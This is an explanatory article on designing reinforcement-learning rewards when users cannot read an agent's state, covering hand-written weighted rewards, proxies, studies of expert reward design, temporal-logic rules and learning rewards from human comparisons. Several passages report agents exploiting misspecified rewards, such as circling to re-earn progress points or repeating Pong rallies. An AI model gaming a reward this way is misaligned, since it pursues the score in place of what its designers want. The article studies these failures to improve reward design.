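# Writing a reward function or comparing behaviours when users cannot read the agent's representation

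## The problem: an agent whose state the user cannot read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward). Over many attempts, training shifts the agent's choices towards those that collect the most reward. Only the reward specifies the agent's task, so anyone who wants the agent to behave in a certain way has to express that behaviour through the reward.

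People do this in two main ways. One is to write a reward function, which is code that computes the reward from the state and the action. The other is to show a person pairs of behaviours, ask which is better in each pair, and have a learning algorithm fit a reward function to the answers. Researchers call the second method preference learning or, especially in work on language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A written reward function needs terms that software can compute from what the agent receives, which is awkward if the agent receives a grid of pixels. Comparisons don't need such terms, but they require many answers.

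### The ladder task

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-dimensional version of Minecraft to illustrate PRESCA, a system that lets users state preferences in concepts they understand. The world is a seven-by-seven grid with planks, a crafting station, a storage area and a target. The agent starts without a ladder and has to drop one at the target. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, craft, do nothing, or drop the ladder once it has reached the target.

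The agent can get a ladder in two ways. It can collect planks and build one at the crafting station, or it can walk into the storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it at the same station. Either way, it then carries the ladder to the cell next to the target, turns to face the target and lets go. A human observer also wants the ladder delivered, but wants the agent to stay out of the storage area.

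The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a set of possible starting states. In the ladder task, a state specifies where the agent is, which way it faces, what it carries and where the objects are. A policy π(a|s) describes the agent's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for a good policy.

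A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions from one run; a short piece of it, cut out to show to a person, is a clip. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

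A reward function expresses preferences by ranking trajectories according to their returns. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks that driver above one who stays parked, which may or may not match the preference of the person who chose the returns.

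Suppose the ladder task rewards only delivery. Building from planks and repairing the broken ladder both end with a ladder at the target, and the shorter trajectory has the higher return when γ is below 1. If the quickest route on a map runs through the storage area, training will send the agent that way. To keep the agent out, as the observer wishes, the reward needs another term, such as "lose points in any state where the agent is inside the storage area".

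That term would take one line of code if the state were given as a row number and a column number. Soni and colleagues instead assume that the agent works on an encoding the human cannot interpret, such as an image. The images in their experiments are 56 by 56 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 9,408 numbers in total, and no single number represents the storage area. An observer can see at once from the picture that the agent is in the green region, but cannot write down the rule for working that out from the 9,408 numbers.

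The grid stands in for harder cases, and much of its difficulty is stipulated. Soni and colleagues gave the images to the classifiers that recognise concepts, while the agent learned by tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps one table entry for each combination of state and action. A developer of a 49-cell world could have given users the coordinates, but there may be no such coordinates for a robot in a kitchen.

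### Three kinds of opacity

A representation is opaque if the user cannot match its parts to anything they could name. Some researchers use the word "inscrutable" instead, and apply it to the agent's input, to the features a network learns from that input, and to a learned reward function. Opacity in each of these causes different problems.

In the ladder task, the user cannot write a reward function because the agent's input is opaque to them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the same point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* about robots that clean a table or scramble an egg. They noted that the reward has to be "a function of the robot's sensors", but a camera and a set of joint sensors give no reading for "the egg is done". A person can still compare behaviours by watching short videos, without reading the sensor data, provided they can judge the behaviour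 from what they see.

The developer partly decides how opaque the agent's input is. *dm_control* (2020), a software library of simulated bodies for testing control algorithms, by default gives the agent measured features of the body it moves. A developer can replace these with camera images, or add images to them, in a few lines of code. The library's robot-arm tasks come in two versions, one with the positions and velocities of the objects on the table and one with a camera view of the workspace. In a simulator, the reward code can use an object's true position from the simulated physics even if the agent receives only pixels, so a developer can write a readable reward for an agent whose own input is opaque. Outside a simulator, this is possible only if someone installs a sensor to measure the quantity the reward uses.

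A neural network that takes in pixels turns them, layer by layer, into learned numerical features that are usually opaque even to the people who trained it. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, see little reason to expect the abstractions a learning system forms to match the ones people use. A person cannot write a reward over opaque features or use them to give the agent advice in its own terms. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, describe a case from character animation and robotics, where researchers train a controller that performs different movements depending on a numerical code. Nobody can tell from a code which movement it will produce, so for each new task the user has to write a reward in ordinary terms and train a second policy to pick the codes. A person can still write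 a reward if some readable quantity is available elsewhere, and opaque features do not interfere with comparing behaviours.

Comparing behaviours produces a learned reward function, or reward model, which is usually another neural network that takes in states and actions and outputs a number. People can answer the comparison questions without understanding this network, but its opacity makes it hard to find out later what the model has learned, correct one part of it, or reuse it. Guan and colleagues find it unclear how a learned reward model could serve several users with different goals. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) observe that standard RLHF relies on "opaque reward functions" and propose splitting the prediction into concepts people can understand.

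In the ladder task, an observer who answered enough comparisons would end up with a network that gives low scores to clips of the agent in the storage area. The observer could not tell from the network whether the low scores were a response to the area, to anything green or to the broken ladder. Comparisons therefore let the user train a reward without reading the agent's state, but the user cannot read the resulting reward either.

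### The trade-off as its authors put it

Soni and colleagues describe a problem with each route in their abstract. Specifying the reward function "can be challenging if the internal representation used by the agent is inscrutable". Learning from comparisons is "unnecessarily cumbersome" if the user could more easily have stated the preference in symbolic terms, that is, in words or concepts with an agreed meaning. The observer of the ladder task faces both problems. "Keep out of the storage area" fully states what the observer wants, but the observer has nowhere to type it and has to convey it by choosing between videos instead.

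Lay users may find it hard to write rewards that lead to the right behaviour even when they can read the agent's state, and an unreadable state makes this harder. A person who compares trajectories cannot give feedback on the preference alone, because a single answer has to cover both the preference and the task. For example, one clip might show the agent fetching the broken ladder from the storage area, while another shows it wandering outside empty-handed. The first clip is better for the task but worse for the preference.

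Kambhampati and colleagues made this argument slightly before PRESCA, writing in 2021 that comparing trajectories is feasible in theory for any kind of preference but "wildly cumbersome" for preferences people can state. They attribute this to the cognitive load of exchanging raw images and motions, which they suggest may be why humans developed symbolic language. An essay in Communications of the ACM draws a comparison with a new employee who declines to hear the company's standard procedures and insists on working them out by watching. The employee might discover something that way, but it would be a wildly inefficient way to learn the job.

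These claims are argued rather than tested. The experiments with PRESCA include no agent trained from comparisons, so the 2022 paper does not measure how cumbersome comparisons would have been in the ladder task. The objection to written rewards also applies only if the user has no readable quantities to write them with, and the objection to comparisons applies only if someone can put the preference into words.

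### Preferences people can name and preferences they can only recognise

Many preferences cannot be put into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked, we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a face without being able to say how, even when questioned. A preference is tacit if the user can recognise it in behaviour but cannot state it, and nameable if the user can state it, as the observer of the ladder task can. Christiano and colleagues had tacit preferences in mind for their comparison method. The first aim they listed was to solve tasks where people can only recognise the desired behaviour, not necessarily demonstrate it.

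The usual example is a simulated humanoid with 21 joints, one of the bodies in *dm_control*. Its three tasks, stand, walk and run, have target speeds of 0, 1 and 10 metres per second. Many styles of movement satisfy these tasks, including running backwards or sideways. Guan and colleagues describe the default reward as a careful weighted sum of explicit factors such as speed and control force, and they note that the agent learns to run at the specified speed but in an unnatural way. Few people could write down what makes a gait natural, even though anyone can see that this one is wrong.

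The humanoid's default input consists of measured features of its body, and a developer can use any of them in a reward, but the developer has no formula for "natural". The ladder task has the opposite difficulty. The preference fits in one short sentence, but the observer can't express it in terms of the state. A designer with an unsatisfactory agent has to find out whether they face one of these problems or both, because a more readable state would have solved the problem for the observer of the ladder task but would do very little for the humanoid.

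*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) observes that people tend to explain tacit matters by pointing and explicit ones in symbols, but that over time they coin words for tacit matters as well. Basketball players, for example, say "pick and roll" for a pattern of movement that would take a long time to describe. Something similar happens in the reward code of *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), where the same humanoid has to walk and its developers added terms about gait. One term keeps each foot's contribution to the stride between a third and two thirds, to prevent what they call "vibrating" gaits. Another limits the range of the knee, and a third penalizes going too long without alternating feet. Each term lets a program check part of what makes a walk look wrong, though a walk could presumably pass all of them and still look odd.

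Many wishes fall in between. Guan and colleagues imagine the owner of a household robot who could never define a natural walk but knows that the robot should walk more softly and take smaller steps at night, when people are asleep. The owner can say how the walk should change but can't specify the resulting walk.

### Who does the work

So far, "the user" has meant several people. The developer builds the agent and decides what it receives as input. The practitioner writes or tunes the reward function and runs the training. The end user lives with the result and often has no training in machine learning. In industrial settings, a domain expert also knows what good performance looks like. Muslimani and colleagues describe reward design as a collaboration in which this expert supplies preferences, constraints or desired outcomes and the practitioner has to turn them into a reward. A later study,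 *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), divided the work in the same way. Practitioners adjusted the weights of a reward function, while one of the researchers played the expert and chose the better clip in each pair.

It matters which of these people is meant by "the user", because a method that saves work for one may shift it to another. Kambhampati and colleagues note that either users or developers can supply the concepts for a shared vocabulary, and that a set of concepts built once can be reused across many systems and users. PRESCA requires the first user who needs a new concept to provide the labels for it, then keeps the concept for later users. In Guan and colleagues' method, the agent's builders normally supply the training labels, so the end user only has to ask for more or less of something.

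Comparisons can also be delegated. The contractors who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues first read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They were applying someone else's goal, and somebody had to put at least that much of it into words before they saw any clips.

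## Writing the reward function by hand

Most hand-written reward functions are weighted sums. The developer picks some terms, each a quantity that a program can compute at every step, and multiplies each term by a weight:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

For a delivery robot, f₁ might be the distance covered towards the customer, with a positive weight, and f₂ might be 1 whenever the robot bumps into something, with a negative weight. The developer has to name the terms and then set the weights. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe the same two steps in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, where a designer has to identify every attribute that matters and express it as a quantity, then combine the quantities into one number. Naming the terms is harder when the developer cannot read the state, but setting the weights is hard even for a developer who can read all of it.

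### Naming the terms

The observer of the ladder task needs a term that equals 1 when the agent is inside the storage area and 0 otherwise, and code has to compute it from the 9,408 numbers in the image. Each grid cell is eight by eight pixels, or 192 numbers. The code has to find the agent in the image and then work out whether its cell belongs to the green storage area. Checking for green alone isn't enough, because the storage area is green whether or not the agent is in it. The experiments use ten maps with the objects in different places, so code that checks fixed pixels could work on one map and fail on another.

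A detector is a program that takes in an image and returns true or false for a statement such as "the agent is in the storage area". A patient programmer could write one by hand for a drawn grid, where the robot looks much the same in every cell. Hardly anyone would try it for a kitchen camera, where the light and the viewing angle keep changing. People usually train detectors for real images on labelled examples, as PRESCA does.

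Developers often avoid computing the reward from the image by using a simulator's own record of positions or by adding a sensor. For the storage area, the sensor could be a pressure mat at the entrance. The reward matters only while the agent is learning, so developers can remove the mat after training, but somebody has to think of it, pay for it and keep it working until then.

A developer may also write the reward in terms of existing detectors. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot, Rob, whose designer, Alice, writes a reward over types of terrain that a classifier predicts from Rob's sensor readings. Rob then reaches lava, which the classifier was not trained on. The classifier's output is meaningless, the reward function turns it into an arbitrary number, and Rob might drive into the lava. Alice's formula looks readable, but its terms mean what she thinks only on terrain that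 the classifier was trained to recognize.

Another option is to use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and usually goes along with what the developer wants. In the ladder task, the experimenters' reward code already registers when the agent picks up the broken ladder, so the developer could penalize the pick-up without referring to the storage area. The agent would then leave the broken ladder alone, but it could still cut through the storage area on its way to the planks.

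At least 13 of the 19 publications on driving agents that Knox and colleagues reviewed used proxies, rewarding behaviour that tends to accompany good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, staying in one lane or steering straight. These rewards can encourage bad driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. One research team reported that its racing agents missed the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. In another well-known failure, an agent that earns points for progress goes round in circles to earn the same points again and never reaches the goal. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

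A developer can also leave out a term. A driving reward that counts progress but not comfort gives a smooth ride the same score as a violent one that covers the same distance. Two terms can overlap as well. If one penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, the reward counts the damage to the car twice, and it becomes harder to tell what effect each weight has.

### Setting the weights

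Even if the observer of the ladder task had a perfect detector, they would still have to decide how many points to deduct for a visit to the storage area.

Soni and colleagues give the agent 1 point for delivering a ladder and 2 for picking up the broken ladder, and deduct 0.0045 for each step. They include the pickup bonus so that the storage route is better under the original reward, and any agent that avoids the storage area must be doing so because of PRESCA. With PRESCA on, the agent loses 2 points for each state that the detector classifies as being in the storage area.

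Let the plank route take m steps, and let the broken-ladder route take n steps and include k states inside the storage area. Write p for the penalty per storage state. Ignoring discounting, the returns are:

Planks: 1 − 0.0045m

Broken ladder: 1 + 2 − 0.0045n − kp

The plank route has the higher return when

p > (2 + 0.0045(m − n)) / k

If the plank route takes 30 steps and the broken-ladder route takes 20, the penalty must exceed 2.045 when k = 1, about 1.02 when k = 2, and about 0.51 when k = 4 to keep the agent out of the storage area. With the actual penalty of 2 and k = 1, the plank route returns 0.865 and the broken-ladder route returns 0.91. The penalty cancels the bonus, so the returns differ only in step costs, and the agent goes through the storage area because that route is shorter. With k = 2, the broken-ladder route's return drops to −1.09 and the agent stays out.

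In practice k is probably at least 2, because the agent is in one storage state when it enters the area and in another once it has picked up the ladder but is still inside. Soni and colleagues' agents did avoid the area on all ten maps, but the paper relies on the penalty being "large enough". Whether 2 is large enough depends on the bonus, the step cost, the lengths of the routes and the number of steps the agent spends inside. The observer, who only wants the agent to keep out, has no reason to know these values.

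A very large penalty works if the detector is never wrong, but it can backfire if the detector gives false alarms. Suppose it gives one in a state that every route has to pass through. At a penalty of 2, the 30-step plank route then returns −1.135, while standing still for 200 steps returns −0.9. The agent does better by never delivering a ladder, and a larger penalty widens the gap.

### Experts with a readable state

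Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people set weights when nothing is hidden from them. They used a small game called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger.

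The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so writing it means choosing four numbers, one for each combination. The 30 participants had all studied or used reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. Giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from that reward. But 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent along the way.

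Booth and colleagues then worked out the best policy under each participant's reward and checked whether it did as well at the real task as the best policy under the simple reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. In the second layout, more than half of the experts' rewards therefore failed to encode the task, even though the experts could read the game's entire state.

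One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible as ratings of how pleasant each situation is. A hungry agent at the water can keep collecting 0.3 per step, but if it leaves for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose points on every step back.

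Most participants (83%) reasoned like this one at some point, deciding how good each situation was and giving it a number to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Scoring each situation separately would cause trouble in the ladder task, because a bonus of 2 and a penalty of 2 look like an even trade when k is left out.

The study also found that people who improve a reward by trial and error can fit its numbers to one learning algorithm. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function this way, by training an agent, watching it, changing the numbers and training again. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended up with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms.

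Changing only the discount factor can have a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the game and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did over training. They then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The experiment covers one game and one hour of work, and a reward had to work in every layout to count as correct. But it does separate the difficulty of an unreadable representation from the ordinary difficulty of writing rewards. A detector would give the observer of the ladder task the missing term, but the observer would still have to choose some numbers, as these experts did when they started with readable terms.

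### Crashes and parked cars

The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed came from respected conferences and journals, but their weights were also wrong. The researchers examined ten of the 19 publications closely. For nine of them, they could estimate the return from driving well and then crashing halfway to the destination, and the return from staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash the higher return.

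Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before it would do better to stay parked. If p is the probability of a successful trip, the two options are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With the returns from the earlier driving example, this becomes 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6, so a car that crashes on one trip in seven still ranks above a parked one. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 55 kilometres. A designer who wanted a million kilometres between crashes would have to set the penalty at about a million rather than 50.

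Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would have allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, going by the researchers' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety hardly applies. The publications date from 2021 or earlier, so they are evidence about how researchers wrote driving rewards at the time, not about cars on the road today.

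One argument for a mild crash penalty is that an agent crashes constantly when it starts learning, and under a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Most of the developers in their review had no such plan. All eight teams that described how they arrived at their reward had adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the agent's driving satisfied them.

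### One environment at a time

In Hungry-Thirsty, many rewards worked in one layout and failed in another. Designers who tune a single set of weights for many environments often have this problem, because a change that fixes one environment can break another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and a program combines them.

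The program treats each of these rewards as a clue to the weights the designer really has in mind. Call the true weights θ, and the weights the designer chose for environment i θ̃ᵢ. The program assumes that the designer is more likely to choose θ̃ᵢ if the behaviour it leads to, ξᵢ, has a high return under the true weights:

P(θ̃ᵢ | θ) ∝ exp(β R(ξᵢ; θ))

The number β expresses how reliable the designer is. The program multiplies these probabilities across all the environments and combines them with a starting guess about θ to get a probability for each possible set of true weights. The robot then plans with the average. In the ladder task, a map where the broken-ladder route includes two storage states would show only that the penalty should exceed about 1, while a map with one storage state would show that it should exceed about 2. The program would give higher probability to weights that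 fit both maps, without the designer ever having to consider the two together.

Ratner and colleagues had 30 online workers set reward weights for grid worlds and 60 set them for a simulated robot arm that had to move past a person and a vase. The workers used sliders to set the weights, either for one environment at a time or for all of them at once. Working on one at a time took 51.4% less time on average. In new environments, the resulting rewards led to 69.8% less regret, meaning the return lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

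The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the trade-offs were already easy, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. The experimenters also showed participants the path the robot was supposed to take, so they never had to decide what they wanted. The features on the sliders were already named, and the observer of the ladder task would still have to arrange that.

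### Scoring a reward against a person's choices

Trial and error is slow partly because the developer has to train an agent to find out whether a reward is any good. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) in 2025 as a check that needs no training. A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better in each. A program then computes the return of every trajectory under the proposed reward and counts how often the returns put a pair in the same order as the person did:

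TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward and in the person's judgement, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts those that tie only in the person's judgement. The score runs from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1, for complete agreement. If a reward's ordering matches an expert's on 12 of 15 pairs and reverses it on the other 3, its TAC is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. If the reward instead gave equal returns to the two trajectories in each of those 3 pairs, the score would be 12/√(15 × 12), or about 0.89.

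The four options in the driving example make six pairs. The reward function ranks the driver who crashes one time in ten above a parked car, while most people would presumably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

TAC depends only on the order of the returns, so multiplying every weight by ten leaves it unchanged, as it should. But TAC counts all mistakes the same. In the driving example, the one wrongly ordered pair would put a dangerous driver on the road, and the score of 0.67 doesn't reflect that. The score also depends on which trajectories the person sees. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, which they produced by partly training agents on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200.

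Their first user study asked 11 practitioners to choose several times between two ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. Participants could consult a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as a domain expert's, but the researchers had generated it from the task's own measure of success. Participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without TAC, 93% with TAC, and 95% with TAC plus a chart of the two rankings. They also rated the work as less demanding with TAC. They seemed to finish sooner, but the difference in time was not statistically significant and excluded the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

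Writing a reward is much harder than choosing between two finished ones. In 2026 Muslimani and colleagues asked another group of 11 practitioners to write one for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. The reward has eight terms, whose weights differ widely in scale. The researcher acting as the expert judged 148 pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All the participants could see each clip's return under their current weights. Six of them also saw the TAC score, which changed whenever they changed a weight.

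The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. Agents from the TAC group landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the group without TAC. The TAC group also reported about 30% less mental effort, though they adjusted the weights nearly as often, 44 times on average against 50.

These averages come from very few people. The standard errors, which measure how uncertain each average is, were 18 percentage points for the TAC group and 20 for the other. Five success rates can average 20% with a standard error of 20 points only if one participant's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more participant's reward had worked, the average would have been about 40%. The reported p-value of 0.042 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only whether TAC helped, and a two-sided test would roughly double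 it.

TAC probably helps, since the results of the two studies point in the same direction and the first found a large effect when comparing each participant's results with and without it. How much it helps someone writing a reward from scratch is very uncertain, partly because both studies gave participants terms that were already suitable. A low TAC score can indicate that something is wrong, but not whether the developer should change a weight or find a missing term. Using TAC also reintroduces comparisons, because somebody has to judge the pairs. Other methods use such judgements to fit the weights automatically.

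### Writing rules instead of numbers

Someone who wants the agent to keep out of the storage area might prefer to write a rule and avoid weights altogether. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about what happens over time. In it, the observer's wish becomes:

G(¬in_storage_area) ∧ F(ladder_at_target)

G means "at all times", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and F means "at some time". The formula therefore requires that the agent is never in the storage area and that it eventually has a ladder at the target. There is no penalty to calculate, but the agent still needs a detector for each of the two facts. Researchers often recommend such languages, arguing that people can read them.

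Siu, Leahy and Mann tested that claim in *STL* (2023). They found 25 relevant papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, none of which had checked whether anyone besides their authors could interpret the formulas. They then ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The experiment used signal temporal logic, a version that can state time limits and numerical thresholds.

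The participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue side had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red side. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification that restricted what blue could do, and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some plan could obey it and still lose, or no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

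Rewriting the formulas as indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants tended to approve the specifications, so they did fairly well on correct ones and badly on faulty ones. They were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed blue to lose, which is the mistake a check is supposed to catch. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but also tended to be overconfident.

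The formulas in this experiment contained between 17 and 49 symbols, and participants had to think through every plan each one allowed. The storage-area rule is far shorter, and most people could probably learn to read it in a minute. The results should worry someone more if they keep adding conditions and exceptions until the rule covers a realistic task.

Writing formulas may be harder than reading them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, the version used in the formula above. Siu and colleagues report that participants made many mistakes when translating English into logic but tended to do well when translating logic into English. Some misunderstood F, and some left out an operator or added an extra one. *Little Tricky Logic* warns that no safeguards exist against this kind of error, because a tool will enforce whatever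 the formula means, whether or not the writer meant it.

People do better with narrower tasks. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users search for clips of an agent's behaviour by specifying how a clip should start, how it should end and what should hold in between. Participants understood the logic behind the queries and could pick out the relevant ones, although many found the tool difficult at first. They were asking about the agent's behaviour one clip at a time, which is much easier than judging every plan that a specification permits.

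Language models can now translate an English requirement into temporal logic, so the user doesn't have to write the formula. The user still has to check whether the formula means what they intended, and *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that this is difficult without training in formal methods. The study asks the models to explain which part of each formula corresponds to which part of the English sentence. It also discusses a program that draws the formula as a timeline.

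## Learning the reward from pairwise comparisons

The observer of the ladder task could compare clips instead of using a detector, a penalty or a formula. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made preference learning practical for agents built on large neural networks, and most later methods keep their procedure.

### The comparison loop

Training starts with an agent that acts more or less at random and a reward model whose outputs mean nothing yet. The following steps then repeat:

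1. The agent acts for a while, and a program cuts clips of a second or two from its trajectories.
2. The program chooses two clips to show.
3. The user picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says they can't tell.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the rewards the model gives it, so its behaviour changes and it produces new clips.

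The reward model scores every step the agent takes, while the user sees less than 1% of them. But the user has to keep comparing clips as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, and they repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips came from an untrained agent, so the comparisons covered few of the situations a competent player gets into.

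### Turning answers into a reward

The agent needs a number at every step, but the user only chooses between clips. The reward model bridges this gap by predicting a reward for each step and adding these up over the clip. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons, then turns two predicted returns into the probability that the user prefers clip A to clip B:

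P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the predicted returns are 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the probability that the user prefers A is 0.73. Returns of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly these predictions fit the answers. For one pair it is:

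loss = −[μ_A ln P(A ≻ B) + μ_B ln P(B ≻ A)]

If the user picks A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the user reports a tie, both are 0.5. The program discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the user picks A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the user picks B. The learning algorithm changes the network's weights to reduce the total loss. An answer that contradicts the prediction therefore moves the two returns towards the opposite order, and does so more strongly when the prediction was more confident.

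A single comparison doesn't show which part of a clip decided the observer's preference. Suppose the observer of the ladder task prefers a clip of the agent walking round the storage area to a clip of it cutting through. The algorithm can reduce the loss by lowering the reward of any state in the second clip, including states on ordinary floor. Over many pairs, ordinary floor appears in both preferred and rejected clips, while the storage area appears mostly in rejected ones, so most of the penalty should end up on the storage area. If the broken ladder always appears in the same clips as the storage area, the model may penalize the ladder instead.

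People also press the wrong key sometimes, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random. This changes the 0.73 in the example to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71. The predicted probability of an answer then never falls below 0.05, so a single answer adds at most about 3.0 to the loss.

### An opaque state in, an opaque reward out

Comparisons work even when the user cannot read the agent's state, because the user judges only behaviour. In the Atari experiments, the agent and the reward model both received four successive screen images of 84 by 84 pixels. That is 28,224 numbers, three times as many as in the ladder task. Nobody had to write a program to find the ball or the enemy ships in these images.

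The user still needs to see whatever the preference is about. The standard rewards for the simulated robots in the same experiments penalize large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because someone watching a video can't see torques. For the same reason, a user comparing videos could hardly teach a robot to save its battery unless the battery level appeared on the screen.

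The resulting reward model is also opaque, which makes it hard to adapt for another user. Suppose a second user of the ladder agent doesn't mind the storage area but wants the planks left alone. A developer could change a hand-written reward by deleting one term and adding another, but the network has no term to delete. Adding a penalty is awkward too, because the network's output has an arbitrary scale and nobody knows how large the penalty should be. The second user would probably have to start comparing clips again, and Guan and colleagues note that each answer carries little information.

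### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. They collected 700 human answers about 1.5-second clips for each of eight simulated robot tasks, and 5,500 answers about 1.7-second clips for each of seven Atari games. An answer usually took three to five seconds, so each task required between half an hour and five hours of human time. For comparison, they trained other agents on answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

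On the robot tasks, agents trained on human answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers produced a better agent than training on the game's score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

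The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers in under an hour, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. The researchers gave these answers themselves, as they did for two of the eight robot tasks. Each result with human answers on the standard tasks also comes from a single training run, so the experiments are better evidence that the method can work than that it works reliably.

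To choose which pairs to show, they trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. A program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most. For example, if the models gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair and 0.5 each for another, the user would see the first pair. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

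The length of the clips mattered more consistently. On the robot tasks, the agent would have needed many more answers to reach the same performance if people had compared single frames instead of clips. People need a moment to understand even a short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which people spent more time watching than getting oriented.

### Getting more from each answer

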